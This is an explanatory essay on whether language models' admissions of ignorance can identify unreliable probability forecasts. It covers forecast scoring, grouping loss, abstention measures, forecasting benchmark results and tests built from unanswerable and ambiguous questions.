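# Can a language model's admissions of ignorance show which of its probability forecasts to distrust?

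## Probability forecasts by language models and the ways a question can be unknown

A large language model is a program that generates text after training on a very large body of writing. People ask these models how likely future events are, such as a party winning an election or a company listing its shares by spring. The reply is usually a probability forecast, a number from 0 to 100% for how likely a stated event is to happen by a stated date. Some replies also contain an admission of ignorance, a sentence saying that nobody can know, that the model lacks the information, or that the question could mean several things. If these admissions came mostly with bad forecasts, users could treat them as a yes/no flag for forecasts that deserve less trust, and collecting them would take almost no extra work. Most of the evidence on whether admissions come mostly with bad forecasts is indirect.

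Suppose a resident asks in October whether the city council will approve a new tram line by 31 December. One model answers 80%, another 50%, and a third only "this cannot be known". The 80% means that, of many events given this probability, about eight in ten should happen. The resident can plan around it and check it later. The 50% is the same kind of claim, but she cannot tell from the number alone whether the model found evenly balanced evidence or had no evidence and defaulted to the middle of the scale. The third model abstains, meaning that it declines to give a number. Its answer is strictly true of nearly every future event, but it gives her no forecast to score afterwards or to use in deciding whether to rent the shop beside the planned stop. An admission of ignorance could flag a forecast as doubtful only when the model also gives a forecast, as in "80%, though this cannot be known".

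### Measuring a forecast

In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) write an event forecast as π̂ = P̂(Z = 1 | I_t), with t < τ. Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, τ is the date on which the question resolves, and I_t is the information available before the forecaster commits to a number at time t. The vertical bar means "given", so a probability depends on the information the forecaster has. Someone who has only the base rate, meaning how often similar events happen, may give the tram line an 80% chance, while someone who has canvassed the councillors gives it 97%. Both can be well calibrated over many such questions.

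Five measures recur in research on these forecasts.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen | Of 100 events at 80%, 80 happen. If only 60 do, the forecasts were overconfident |
| Discrimination | How well forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not | Forecasts average 70% for events that happened and 30% for events that did not |
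| Brier score | Mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0); lower is better | A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, over groups of similar forecasts | 70 of 100 events at 80% happen (gap 0.10) and 28 of 100 at 30% (gap 0.02), so the ECE is 0.06 |
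| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | Chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing | Events that happened had 90% and 60%, the others 70% and 20%. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, which gives 0.75 |

A forecaster can do well on calibration and badly on discrimination, or the reverse. If a third of all questions resolve yes, a forecaster who always answers one third is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Halving every forecast of a good forecaster leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but makes the probabilities badly wrong. AUROC is also useful outside forecasting. In tests of self-assessment, the positive cases are the questions a model answers correctly, and the score is its stated confidence. ECE needs careful interpretation because it depends on how the analyst groups the forecasts,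 and small groups can show gaps between forecasts and outcomes by chance.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is also a proper score, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected result by stating the probability she actually holds. The algebra is short. Let p be the chance of the event given the information, and f the forecast. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p).

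The term (f − p)² is the penalty for a forecast f that differs from the true probability p, and it is zero only when the two are equal. The term p(1 − p) comes from the event's own uncertainty, and no choice of f changes it. In March 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark ForecastBench, began to publish a rescaled version of the Brier score called the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that a forecaster who always gives coin-flip odds scores 50% on this index and one with perfect foresight scores 100%. The rescaling doesn't change the rankings.

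### An honest 50%

A forecast is unreliable if it belongs to a group whose events happen at a rate clearly different from the stated probability. The definition needs a group because a single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. An event with an 80% chance should still fail to happen one time in five. The group also has to be fairly large, because small groups vary a lot by chance. If 20 events each have a 50% chance, between 6 and 14 of them will happen about 96% of the time.

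Suppose a model gives 50% to each of 200 close council votes, and 100 pass. It also gives 50% to each of 200 small companies finding a buyer within the year, having found no information about any of them, and 20 do. Both sets of forecasts have a Brier score of 0.25, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. The votes passed at exactly the forecast rate, so their entire score comes from the p(1 − p) term. For the takeovers that term is only 0.09, and the other 0.16 is the penalty for forecasting 50% when the actual rate was 10%. The council forecasts would have served a user well, but someone who relied on the takeover forecasts would have seriously overpaid for shares.

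The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. Forecasts of 80% for events that happen 95% of the time are fifteen points off, yet their expected Brier score is 0.07, far better than the 0.25 expected from an accurate forecast of 50%. A flag that falls mainly on coin-flip questions will therefore pick out forecasts with high Brier scores, even if none of them misstates the odds.

### Four reasons for not knowing

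The tram question could defeat a model in several ways, and each calls for a different response.

The council may have voted last Tuesday and put the minutes online. A model whose knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data holds little or nothing) was a year ago would not know about the vote. This is a knowledge gap, which the model could close by learning the missing fact. The literature calls it epistemic uncertainty. The model should search for the fact or, if it has no search tool, say which fact is missing.

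The word "approve" may also be ambiguous. The chance might be 90% if a committee's recommendation counts as approval, but 55% if only the full council's final vote counts. An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading, and its answer depends on the reading. In *Knowledge of Knowledge*, Amayuelas, Wong and colleagues (2023) collected 3,437 questions without definite answers from crowd workers, and they give the example "What is the exact weight of a watermelon?" Following earlier work, they call uncertainty about a question's meaning denotational uncertainty and distinguish it from epistemic uncertainty. More facts about trams will not resolve the ambiguity, so the model should ask which reading the user intends or give a probability for each.

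Perhaps the council withdrew the plan in May, so there is nothing left to approve. The question then rests on a false premise, like the one in the same collection about which city would hold the next Olympics "if Detroit hadn't been elected". The model should reject the premise and explain why. But a forecasting question with a false premise often still has a good answer. A withdrawn plan will almost certainly not pass by 31 December, so the probability is close to zero, and a reply of 80% is a large error.

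Finally, the plan may still be active, the question clear and the record fully searched, while the council is evenly split and one member is undecided. The vote is then an unpredictable event, meaning that no available information settles it. This is usually called aleatoric uncertainty. A useful reply is a probability near the base rate for such votes, adjusted slightly for any weak evidence. Amayuelas and colleagues place "What will be the top performing stock in 10 years?" among the things people cannot know, and some benchmarks count such questions about the future as unanswerable, although a forecaster can put a probability on every candidate stock.

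People disagree about how much of the future is unpredictable in this sense. Scott Alexander's blog post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026) discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film takings. This could mean that little remained to predict, but Alexander argues that the gains look small because the percentages describe a measure of average error. In the sports data, the markets' gain over the simple model was half as large as the gain from knowing the two teams' win-loss records, and leagues work hard to keep matches even. He gives odds of about 70–30 that AI forecasters will far surpass the best humans rather than level off near them. If they do, many events that look unpredictable today reflect gaps in knowledge that a better forecaster could fill. A model that has not searched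 for information can seldom justify saying "This cannot be known", which is a much stronger claim than "I do not know".

### Knowing, and being aware of it

A model can have an answer or lack one, and its output may not show which. Amayuelas and colleagues set out the combinations in a grid that Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, made famous. They give the boiling point of water as a known known and the number of planets in the universe as a known unknown. An unknown known is something people can do without being able to say how, such as digesting food. Their example of an unknown unknown is the workings of gravity before anyone had discovered it.

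That grid sorts questions by what humanity knows, so it needs adjusting for a model. Last Tuesday's vote is a known known for the local newspaper, but a model whose training data ends earlier cannot know the result. The adjusted grid compares what the model knows with what it tells the user. A model may have what it needs for the tram forecast and give a number without disclaimers. It may lack the result of the vote and say that its information ends last year. It may have the relevant facts but disclaim them anyway, leading the user to discard a sound forecast. Or it may lack the result of the vote, or miss the withdrawn plan, and still answer 80% without a disclaimer, with three paragraphs of reasons. This last case is unawareness, a failure to recognise that a question lies beyond what the model knows or can know.

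Unawareness limits how well any flag can work, because admissions of ignorance can mark only the cases in which the model's output reflects the problem. The forecasts most likely to hurt a user may be unflagged, so a test has to count the bad forecasts that were not flagged as well as the flagged ones that turned out fine.

### How well models forecast now

Language models now forecast well enough that it matters which of their forecasts to distrust. Not long ago, a user could reasonably have ignored them all. On ForecastBench, the median member of the public ranked second in 2024, behind only the superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting tournaments), but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025 as models moved ahead.

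By July 2026 the gap to the superforecasters had also closed, or nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The evidence is strongest for questions that the benchmark generates from data series such as share prices. Cassi's system was the first named system to rank above the superforecaster median on questions from prediction markets, which depend more on judgement about one-off events.

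Two objections to the comparison with superforecasters deserve weight. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and, as it acknowledges, uses statistical extrapolation to cover the time since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* strongly objects that the systems are being compared with a fixed record of past human performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. The second objection, from a forum post by Dominus (2026), concerns the market questions, where forecasters are given the market's own price. None of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark by 11 August, including Cassi's system and the superforecaster median, beat that price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. Parity between those two on the market questions may partly mean that both stayed close to the same price.

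Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the frozen baseline by having ten professional forecasters and a field of bots answer the same new questions each season. Its head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two sides gave to the actual outcome. In the second quarter of 2025, the team of the ten best bots scored −20.03 against the professionals, which on yes/no questions means giving the true outcome about 18% less probability, in relative terms. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports scores of −1.25 for spring 2026 and −0.26 for the summer, and the summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). Professionals still hold the top four places in the individual rankings.

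The open tournaments show similar results. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs second and fifth and humans third and fourth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. While that Cup was still running, Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) cautioned that such results are closer to exhibition matches than to strict comparisons. The caution carries some weight because its author works with Preseen, one of the competing AI firms.

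The leading entrants are mostly specialised systems that search the news, combine several models and often recalibrate or cap the result, so their scores do not show how accurate a chatbot's forecast is when a person simply types in a question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) puts general models about six months behind. It also says that AI has not yet reached parity on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock-market crash. The Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier and found models significantly worse at them than at ordinary questions, apparently because the models did not fully understand such questions. The experts Alexander consulted expected gradual improvement but still rated AI below the top superforecasters on conditional questions.

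## What an admission of ignorance must do to improve a forecast

A user who records a model's forecasts and their outcomes can correct some of its errors without reading its reasoning. If events forecast at 80% have happened only 73% of the time, she can treat each new 80% as 73%. Replacing a stated probability with the observed rate for similar forecasts is called recalibration. An admission of ignorance helps her only if it changes the probability she should use. For that to happen, among forecasts with the same stated probability, those with an admission must come true at a different rate from those without one.

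### The value of a flag

Take all the forecasts that share one stated probability p. Let w be the share with a flag, r₁ the rate at which flagged events happen, r₀ the rate for unflagged events, and r the rate for all of them together, so that r = wr₁ + (1 − w)r₀. A user who recalibrates without the flag forecasts r every time and can expect a Brier score of r(1 − r). A user who also looks at the flag forecasts r₁ for flagged events and r₀ for the rest, and can expect wr₁(1 − r₁) + (1 − w)r₀(1 − r₀). The flag lowers the score by the difference:

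r(1 − r) − wr₁(1 − r₁) − (1 − w)r₀(1 − r₀) = wr₁² + (1 − w)r₀² − r² = w(1 − w)(r₁ − r₀)².

The expression in the middle is the variance of the event rate between flagged and unflagged forecasts. For a model that uses many different probabilities, the overall gain is the average of these variances,

E[Var(E[y | p, F] | p)],

where y is the outcome (1 or 0) and F is the flag.

Suppose a model gives 80% to 1,000 events and admits ignorance about 200 of them.

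| | Flagged | Unflagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 80% | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Events that happened | 110 (55%) | 624 (78%) | 734 (73.4%) |
| Brier score at 80%, as stated | 0.310 | 0.172 | 0.200 |
| Brier score at 73.4% for all | 0.281 | 0.174 | 0.195 |
| Brier score at 55% if flagged, 78% if not | 0.248 | 0.172 | 0.187 |

Recalibration alone improves the score by 0.0044. The flag improves it by another 0.0085, which is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.23². If the flagged events had also happened 78% of the time, the flag would have added nothing, however sincere the admissions. It would also add nothing if 80% forecasts came true half the time with or without a flag, because all of them would be equally and badly unreliable.

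The gain also depends on how often the model uses the flag. If the gap is still 23 points but the model flags only 5% of forecasts, the gain drops to 0.0025. Because this figure is averaged over all forecasts, it understates how much a rare flag can help a user whose forecast is flagged.

We can judge the size of 0.0085 by comparing it with results that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) report in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They arranged calls to one model, Claude Opus 4.6, in five ways, such as a debate or a pipeline of stages, and had each arrangement forecast 100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The Brier scores ranged from 0.153 to 0.181. If a flag lowered the Brier score by 0.0085 at every stated probability, the improvement would be about 30% of the gap between the best and worst arrangements.

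They also split the score using meteorologist Allan Murphy's 1973 formula: Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution. Uncertainty depends only on how evenly the outcomes divide, reliability is the squared calibration error, and resolution measures how far event rates at different stated probabilities differ from the overall rate. For the best arrangement, the sum was 0.249 + 0.013 − 0.109. Recalibration can remove the reliability term of 0.013. A useful flag raises resolution above 0.109 because it separates forecasts with the same stated probability.

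Statisticians studied subgroups hidden behind a single probability before anyone applied the idea to admissions of ignorance. In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) describe a classifier that assigns a 60% cancer risk to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. The classifier is calibrated, but the group could combine one subgroup in which everyone has cancer with another in which only 20% do. If the subgroups were equal in size, a flag that separated them would allow forecasts of 100% and 20%, cutting the Brier score from 0.24 to 0.08. The loss from treating the two subgroups alike is called the grouping loss. Recalibration cannot reduce it, because the average forecast is already right.

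Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that the grouping loss is the sum of an explained part, the variance between groups that an analyst can identify, and a residual part, the variance within those groups. An admission of ignorance is one way to form the groups, so its value is the explained part. The residual includes the loss from unawareness, as when forecasts on withdrawn tram plans get the same 80% as sound forecasts and nothing in the output distinguishes them.

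Their experiments suggest where a flag could help. They trained a language model to judge whether a question belonged to a given topic, using five topics, and then tested it on those five and on five new ones. They found grouping loss on the new topics, even after recalibration, but no evidence of it on the familiar ones. Image classifiers similarly showed substantial grouping loss on paintings, toys and origami versions of familiar objects, and little or none on ordinary photographs. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective (2024)* extended the measurement to models that generate text. Forecasting questions about events after the knowledge cutoff may resemble the unfamiliar material more than the familiar. That is a guess, though, and grouping loss would show only that some flag could help, not that the model's admissions of ignorance would.

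### Why withholding flagged forecasts can mislead

A service that publishes forecasts might drop those flagged by an admission of ignorance and report the average score of the rest. Suppose its model gives 90% to 800 events, of which 640 happen, and 50% to another 200, of which 100 happen, and admits ignorance about exactly those 200. Dropping them improves the average Brier score from 0.186 to 0.170, but it removes the only reliable forecasts and keeps 800 that overstate the probability by ten percentage points. By the formula above, the flag is worth zero, because all the 50% forecasts carry it and none of the 90% forecasts do, so a user who already has the probability learns nothing more from the flag.

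Selective prediction, in which a system may decline some questions, has two standard measures. Coverage is the share of questions on which the system gives a prediction, and selective risk is the average loss on those questions. In the example, coverage fell from 100% to 80% and selective risk from 0.186 to 0.170. The option to decline is called the reject option, and in 1970 C. K. Chow described its trade-off between errors and refusals for pattern-recognition machines. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of d, the machine should answer only when its chance of error is below d.

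The rule carries over to probability forecasts with one change. A calibrated forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), so if each refusal carries a penalty of d, a forecaster should decline whenever p(1 − p) exceeds d. At d = 0.20, she would decline every forecast between about 28% and 72%. *Bounded-Abstention Multi-horizon Time-series Forecasting (2026)* proves a similar result for forecasts of a whole series of future values. When the forecaster must still cover a fixed share of the series, the best rule is to abstain where the expected risk, summed over the series, is highest. Any such rule would decline forecasts of fair coin flips first. It selects easy questions, which may suit a gambler who can choose her bets, but it doesn't show a user which forecasts to distrust.

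Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, propose instead that a system withhold a forecast only when its probability is untrustworthy. They consider a patient whose true chance of developing lung cancer is 30%. A system that withholds uncertain cases would drop this patient, although the 30% is correct and could change the treatment. Their aim is for the remaining forecasts to match outcomes, so that 30% of patients given a 30% forecast develop cancer. In their toy model, a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right whenever a yes/no marker is on and too low by a fixed amount Δ whenever it is off (apart from a cap at 100%). Keeping only the cases with the marker on removes the calibration error entirely, however close to 50% their probabilities are.

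Fisch and colleagues had to train a small separate network to produce the marker, from inputs such as the model's confidence and how unusual the case looked. Selecting predictions with this network reduced a summary measure of calibration error by 18–25% across image and lung-scan tasks, compared with the usual method of keeping the most confident predictions. So a signal other than the stated probability can identify untrustworthy probabilities, at least in those tasks. However, the network learned from labelled outcomes, and a chatbot has had no such training in when to say "nobody can know" unless its developer provided it.

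### Making silence cost something

If a declined question counts as a Brier score of zero, the best possible, nobody can beat a forecaster who always declines. If declined questions are left out of the average, a forecaster can get a nearly perfect score by answering only near-certain questions, such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Either scheme would reward a model for calling nearly every question unknowable, so a sensible evaluation has to penalize declining.

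One way is to require a minimum coverage, as Fisch and colleagues do when they suggest making predictions on at least 80% of inputs. Another is to use a default forecast wherever the model abstains. Any honest and better-informed forecast beats a default of 50% on average. The base rate, where one exists, is harder to beat, and the current market price is harder still.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) score a system's answers to factual questions using a threshold τ. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and declining earns zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds τ. At τ = 0.85, one wrong answer cancels out nearly six correct ones. They trained a separate component to decide which of a model's answers to release. It averaged +0.042 per question over two thresholds on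 the question set TriviaQA, but −0.012 on another set, NQ-Open, where a system that never answered would have scored higher. Yet the component had become better at ranking right answers above wrong ones on NQ-Open, with AUROC rising from 0.648 to 0.787. An admission of ignorance could likewise be informative and still leave the user worse off than if she had ignored the model.

A related problem arises when comparing two systems that decline to answer at different rates. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, describe one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first model gives wrong answers to 0.05% of all questions, and the second to 8%. But the second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions on which its confidence was highest.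 They therefore compare systems at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions answered. They also point out that withholding answers at random lowers the share of questions answered wrongly without improving any decision.

Dropping the forecasts flagged by an admission of ignorance should improve the remaining forecasts more than dropping the same number of forecasts closest to 50%. Random withholding is too weak a comparison, because dropping 50% forecasts would easily beat it even if they were well calibrated. If dropping the flagged forecasts does no better than dropping those closest to 50%, the user can ignore the admissions and look at the probabilities.

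### A direct test

No published study seems to have compared flagged and unflagged forecasts at the same stated probability on ordinary forecasting questions, though the comparison would be fairly simple. A researcher would decide beforehand which statements count as an admission of ignorance, then ask a model for a probability on every question, including those it calls unanswerable. The questions have to concern events that are still undecided when the model answers. Once the outcomes are known, the researcher would compare how often the events happened for flagged and unflagged forecasts that gave the same probability.

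How many forecasts this takes depends mostly on the size of the gap. The usual standard is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning that a study would detect a real gap four times in five and report a gap where none exists one time in twenty. With four unflagged forecasts to each flagged one, the number of flagged forecasts needed is about

n₁ = 7.85 × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₀(1 − r₀)/4] / (r₁ − r₀)².

| Flagged and unflagged event rates | Flagged forecasts | Unflagged forecasts |
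|---|---|---|
| 55% and 78% (23 points) | 43 | 172 |
| 68% and 78% (10 points) | 205 | 820 |
| 73% and 78% (5 points) | about 750 | about 3,000 |

If a fifth of forecasts are flagged, a 10-point gap would allow an improvement of only 0.0016 in the Brier score, so a study of a thousand forecasts can show both that a flag works and that it can barely improve the score. Testing the improvement in the Brier score directly takes more forecasts. For the 23-point gap, it would take around 880 instead of the 215 needed to test the gap itself, even if the researcher knew the right recalibration in advance.

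These figures assume that outcomes are independent, but forecasting questions often come in clusters. Forecasts on ten questions about one election can all go wrong together when the polls miss. If questions come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, and the model tends to flag whole groups, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, from 215 to about 470. Asking the model the same question five times adds no new outcomes.

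In the study by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 100 questions were too few to distinguish the best arrangement from the worst. The two differed by 0.028, more than three times the value of the flag in the example, but the difference was not statistically significant even before correction for the study's ten comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved forecasts, and that detecting the smaller gaps between neighbouring arrangements would take 1,500–2,000. Correction for multiple comparisons would also matter for flags, because a researcher who tries twenty phrases, such as "I'm not sure" and "this is inherently unpredictable", can expect one to look useful by luck.

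Even with a single phrase, the measured value of a flag tends to be too high. If flags are assigned at random, the flagged and unflagged forecasts will still have slightly different event rates, and because the formula squares the difference, these chance gaps never cancel. The average false gain is r(1 − r)/n, where r is the overall event rate and n is the number of forecasts. For 100 forecasts at the example's rate, that is about 0.002, nearly a quarter of the useful flag's value. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derive a correction that subtracts this excess, which lowers the estimate on the full 1,000 forecasts only from 0.0085 to 0.0082. Alternatively, the researcher can estimate the event rates from earlier questions and score the adjusted forecasts on later ones, as a user would also have to do.

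Few models will say exactly 80% often enough to test the flag at that probability alone, so a researcher may pool nearby probabilities, which can make a useless flag look useful. Suppose a model makes 500 forecasts of 70% and 500 of 90%, all calibrated, and flags 200 of the 70% forecasts. In the pooled data, flagged events happen 70% of the time and unflagged ones 82.5%. The flag then appears to lower the Brier score by 0.0025, although it adds nothing at either stated probability. Narrow bands reduce the problem, and a regression that predicts the outcome from both the stated probability and the flag largely avoids it. Forecasts below 50% also need to be restated as forecasts that the event won't happen, so 20% for an event becomes 80% against it. Otherwise an overconfident model's flagged 80% forecasts, whose events happen too rarely, would cancel out its flagged 20% forecasts, whose events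 happen too often.

The researcher has to keep the forecasts the same while adding or removing the flag for ignorance. Asking a model what it does not know may change its forecast, so some questions should be asked without that request. Training a model to admit ignorance may also change its forecasts. Zhang and colleagues compared a model trained to abstain with a good outside filter on the untrained model, and found the two about equally precise. The untrained model had got wrong 84.3% of the questions the trained model declined and 84.6% of those the filter withheld. The trained model's remaining advantage came from giving better answers. A forecasting model trained to admit ignorance could likewise improve its Brier score even if its admissions did not show which forecasts to distrust.

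### Shrinking, withholding and looking further

If a flag passes the test, the user can move flagged forecasts towards the base rate. With a base rate of 40%, a forecast of 80% becomes 40% + λ(80% − 40%), where λ is the share of the distance that the user keeps. For the flagged events in the example, the best λ is 0.375, which gives 55%. Every question still has a forecast, and the user gets the full improvement of 0.0085.

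The admission does not have to state how far off the forecast is. In *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024) give the example of a model that reports 0.9 whenever it is right and 0.8 whenever it is wrong. Both numbers are badly calibrated, but they perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Past outcomes can show how far off the forecasts are, but many outcomes are needed. Plaut and colleagues set a usable threshold for declining multiple-choice questions from only 20 labelled examples, but an event rate of 55% estimated from 20 forecasts has a standard error of 11 points.

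Shrinking forecasts because of a flag that has not passed the test is risky. If the flagged events happen 78% of the time, cutting their forecasts from 80% to 55% worsens the average score over all 1,000 forecasts by about 0.011, which is more than the working flag improved it. The cut improves the score only if the true rate for flagged events is below 67.5%, the midpoint of 80% and 55%.

In the example, withholding does slightly worse than shrinking when both are scored on all 1,000 questions. With a default of 50% in place of each withheld forecast, the score is 0.188, against 0.187 after shrinking, and the user loses what little information the flagged forecasts held. The 800 unflagged forecasts score 0.172 as stated, but that figure isn't comparable because it leaves out the flagged questions. Withholding makes more sense when a bad number would do more harm than no number, as when a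 reader is likely to take any percentage at face value or can avoid the decision. A trader can skip a bet, for example, but the resident who wants to rent the shop by the tram stop has to decide either way.

A system can also use the flag to decide how to make a forecast. *TimeSeek (2026)* treats forecasting as a choice among answering at once, searching before answering, and adopting the market price, and a system could use the flag to decide when not to answer at once. This can help even if the flagged forecasts are well calibrated. Suppose 200 flagged forecasts of 80% come true 80% of the time, but a search would show that half of the events are certain and the other half have a 60% chance. The search would lower the average Brier score from 0.16 to 0.12, even though the earlier formula may give the flag a value of zero. The flag is useful here if searching helps more on flagged questions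 than on unflagged ones, which a researcher can test by searching on a random sample of both.

Searching helps little when a question is ambiguous or a council hasn't made its decision, so an "I don't know" without a reason will lead to many wasted searches. How often a model asks for help is also a poor guide to whether it asks at the right times. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose between solving a problem and passing it to a stronger system. One version chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematics problems and could solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its choices were right. Random choices at the same rate would have been right about 71% of the time.

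## Tests with unanswerable and ambiguous questions

Researchers usually test admissions of ignorance on questions sorted in advance into answerable and unanswerable. They mix the two kinds, put them to a model without saying which is which, and count the questions it declines. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines, and precision is the share of its declined questions that were unanswerable. Suppose a test has 100 questions of each kind, and a model declines 70 of the unanswerable ones and 10 of the answerable ones. Its recall is 70% and its precision is 87.5%. Many studies combine the two into F1, their harmonic mean, which is 0.78 here. A model that declined everything would still get 0.67 on this test, so an F1 score means little without that baseline.

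These tests can cover thousands of questions at once because researchers don't have to wait for events to happen. But they measure agreement with the researchers' labels, which may not match whether the model's answer would have been wrong.

### Finding the admissions

Researchers use programs to find admissions of ignorance because reading tens of thousands of answers by hand would take too long. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, collected sentences that express uncertainty and measured how close in meaning each part of an answer was to them. A similarity above 0.75 counted as an admission. All the sentences came from two families of OpenAI models, so, as they acknowledge, the method may miss doubt that another model words differently. It can also count sentences that don't admit ignorance. Amayuelas and colleagues, who used a similar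 method, give "It is difficult to predict the future" as an example of wording that should count, but a forecaster could easily open with that sentence and then give a well-supported forecast of 80%.

More recent studies have a second language model judge each answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and checked its judgments against their own hand labels. The judge agreed with those labels 88% of the time and found 83% of the admissions. It was also given a label showing whether the model should have declined, though its instructions warned that this label might be wrong. The label may have biased the judge towards finding admissions where the model should have declined, which would make every model look better.

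The judge's instructions define an admission broadly enough to include an approximate answer with a note about the model's knowledge cutoff, so "80%, though my information ends last year" would score the same as a refusal, even though it gives a forecast. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a version of these instructions that also counts "making assumptions" and leaves out the label. A model that stated its assumption that "approve" meant the full council's vote, and then answered 55%, might count as abstaining under this version but not under the original. Recall figures from different studies are therefore only roughly comparable.

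### Question sets from 2023

Yin and colleagues built SelfAware, one of the first large collections of unanswerable questions. From 2,858 questions on websites such as Quora, they kept the 1,032 that three analysts, working separately and free to search the web, all considered unanswerable. They added 2,337 similar questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. GPT-4, the strongest model they tested, had an F1 of 0.755 for identifying the unanswerable questions in a sample of 100, against an average of 0.849 for two human volunteers. A model that declined every question would have scored about 0.47 on the full set.

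The labels describe what people know, so a model can lose points for declining questions it would have got wrong. GPT-4 answered only 43% of the answerable questions correctly. If a model with the same knowledge declined every unanswerable question and every question it would have got wrong, about 1,340 of the 2,337 answerable questions would count as false alarms. Its F1 would be 0.61, well below GPT-4's, even though its admissions of ignorance would perfectly predict its errors.

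Amayuelas and colleagues matched their 3,437 unknown questions with 3,447 known ones. GPT-4 had an F1 of 0.762 at telling them apart, compared with 0.67 for declining every question. When set to make both kinds of error equally common, the detector still misclassified about a quarter of the known questions and about a quarter of the unknown ones. Training on the collection raised the F1 of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model from 0.545 to 0.788, though trained models became slightly less accurate on the known questions.

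It is hard to find out what a model's training data contained. *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by asking about things that do not exist. Its test, UnknownBench, has questions about invented animals, foods and medicines, ordinary search queries with one noun replaced by an invented word, and questions with false premises. The researchers searched the answers for keywords of refusal, apology or denial. GPT-4 was best at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, but it refused only 65.1% of the unanswerable ones and also refused 12.1% of the answerable ones. A version of Llama 2 without chat training refused about 7% of each kind.

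Liu and colleagues also noticed that models rarely hedged in words unless instructed to, and tended either to refuse or to answer with no sign of doubt. When GPT-4 rated how confident the answers sounded, five of 11 models were right less often at confidence level 4 than at level 2. The confidence scores that models gave on request matched their accuracy considerably better. Asking a model for a number is therefore a better way to learn how sure it is than judging the tone of its answer.

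### What AbstentionBench found

AbstentionBench brought much of this material together. Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta adapted 17 existing datasets and made three more by deleting the background from mathematics and science problems. They tested 20 models on the collection, which has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions of six types. The recall figures below are for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Type | Example | Recall |
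|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics? | 79% |
| False premise | When did George Orwell write *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer*? | 53% |
| Stale (the answer may have changed since training) | The current audience score of a television series | 95% |
| Subjective | Who is the most innovative living inventor? | 73% |
| Underspecified context | A counsellor advises Betty and James. Who wants to study science? | 69% |
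| Underspecified intent | When did "we" last miss the college basketball tournament? | 82% |

The tram question could fall into several of these types. Last Tuesday's vote would make it stale, the withdrawn plan would give it a false premise, and the unclear word "approve" would leave its intent underspecified. Llama 3.1 8B missed nearly half of the false premises. Its 95% on stale questions should be read with some caution, because recall was only 74% on a smaller sample of the same data.

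Scores ranged from nearly perfect on Known Unknowns, a small set from an older benchmark called BIG-Bench, to almost zero recall on medical questions from which the researchers had removed the patient's details. Model size hardly mattered. Llama 3.1 averaged 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Precision was close to 100% on most datasets, so models seldom declined a question they should have answered. If forecasting worked the same way, an admission of ignorance would be a fairly trustworthy warning, but many questions that needed a warning would not get one.

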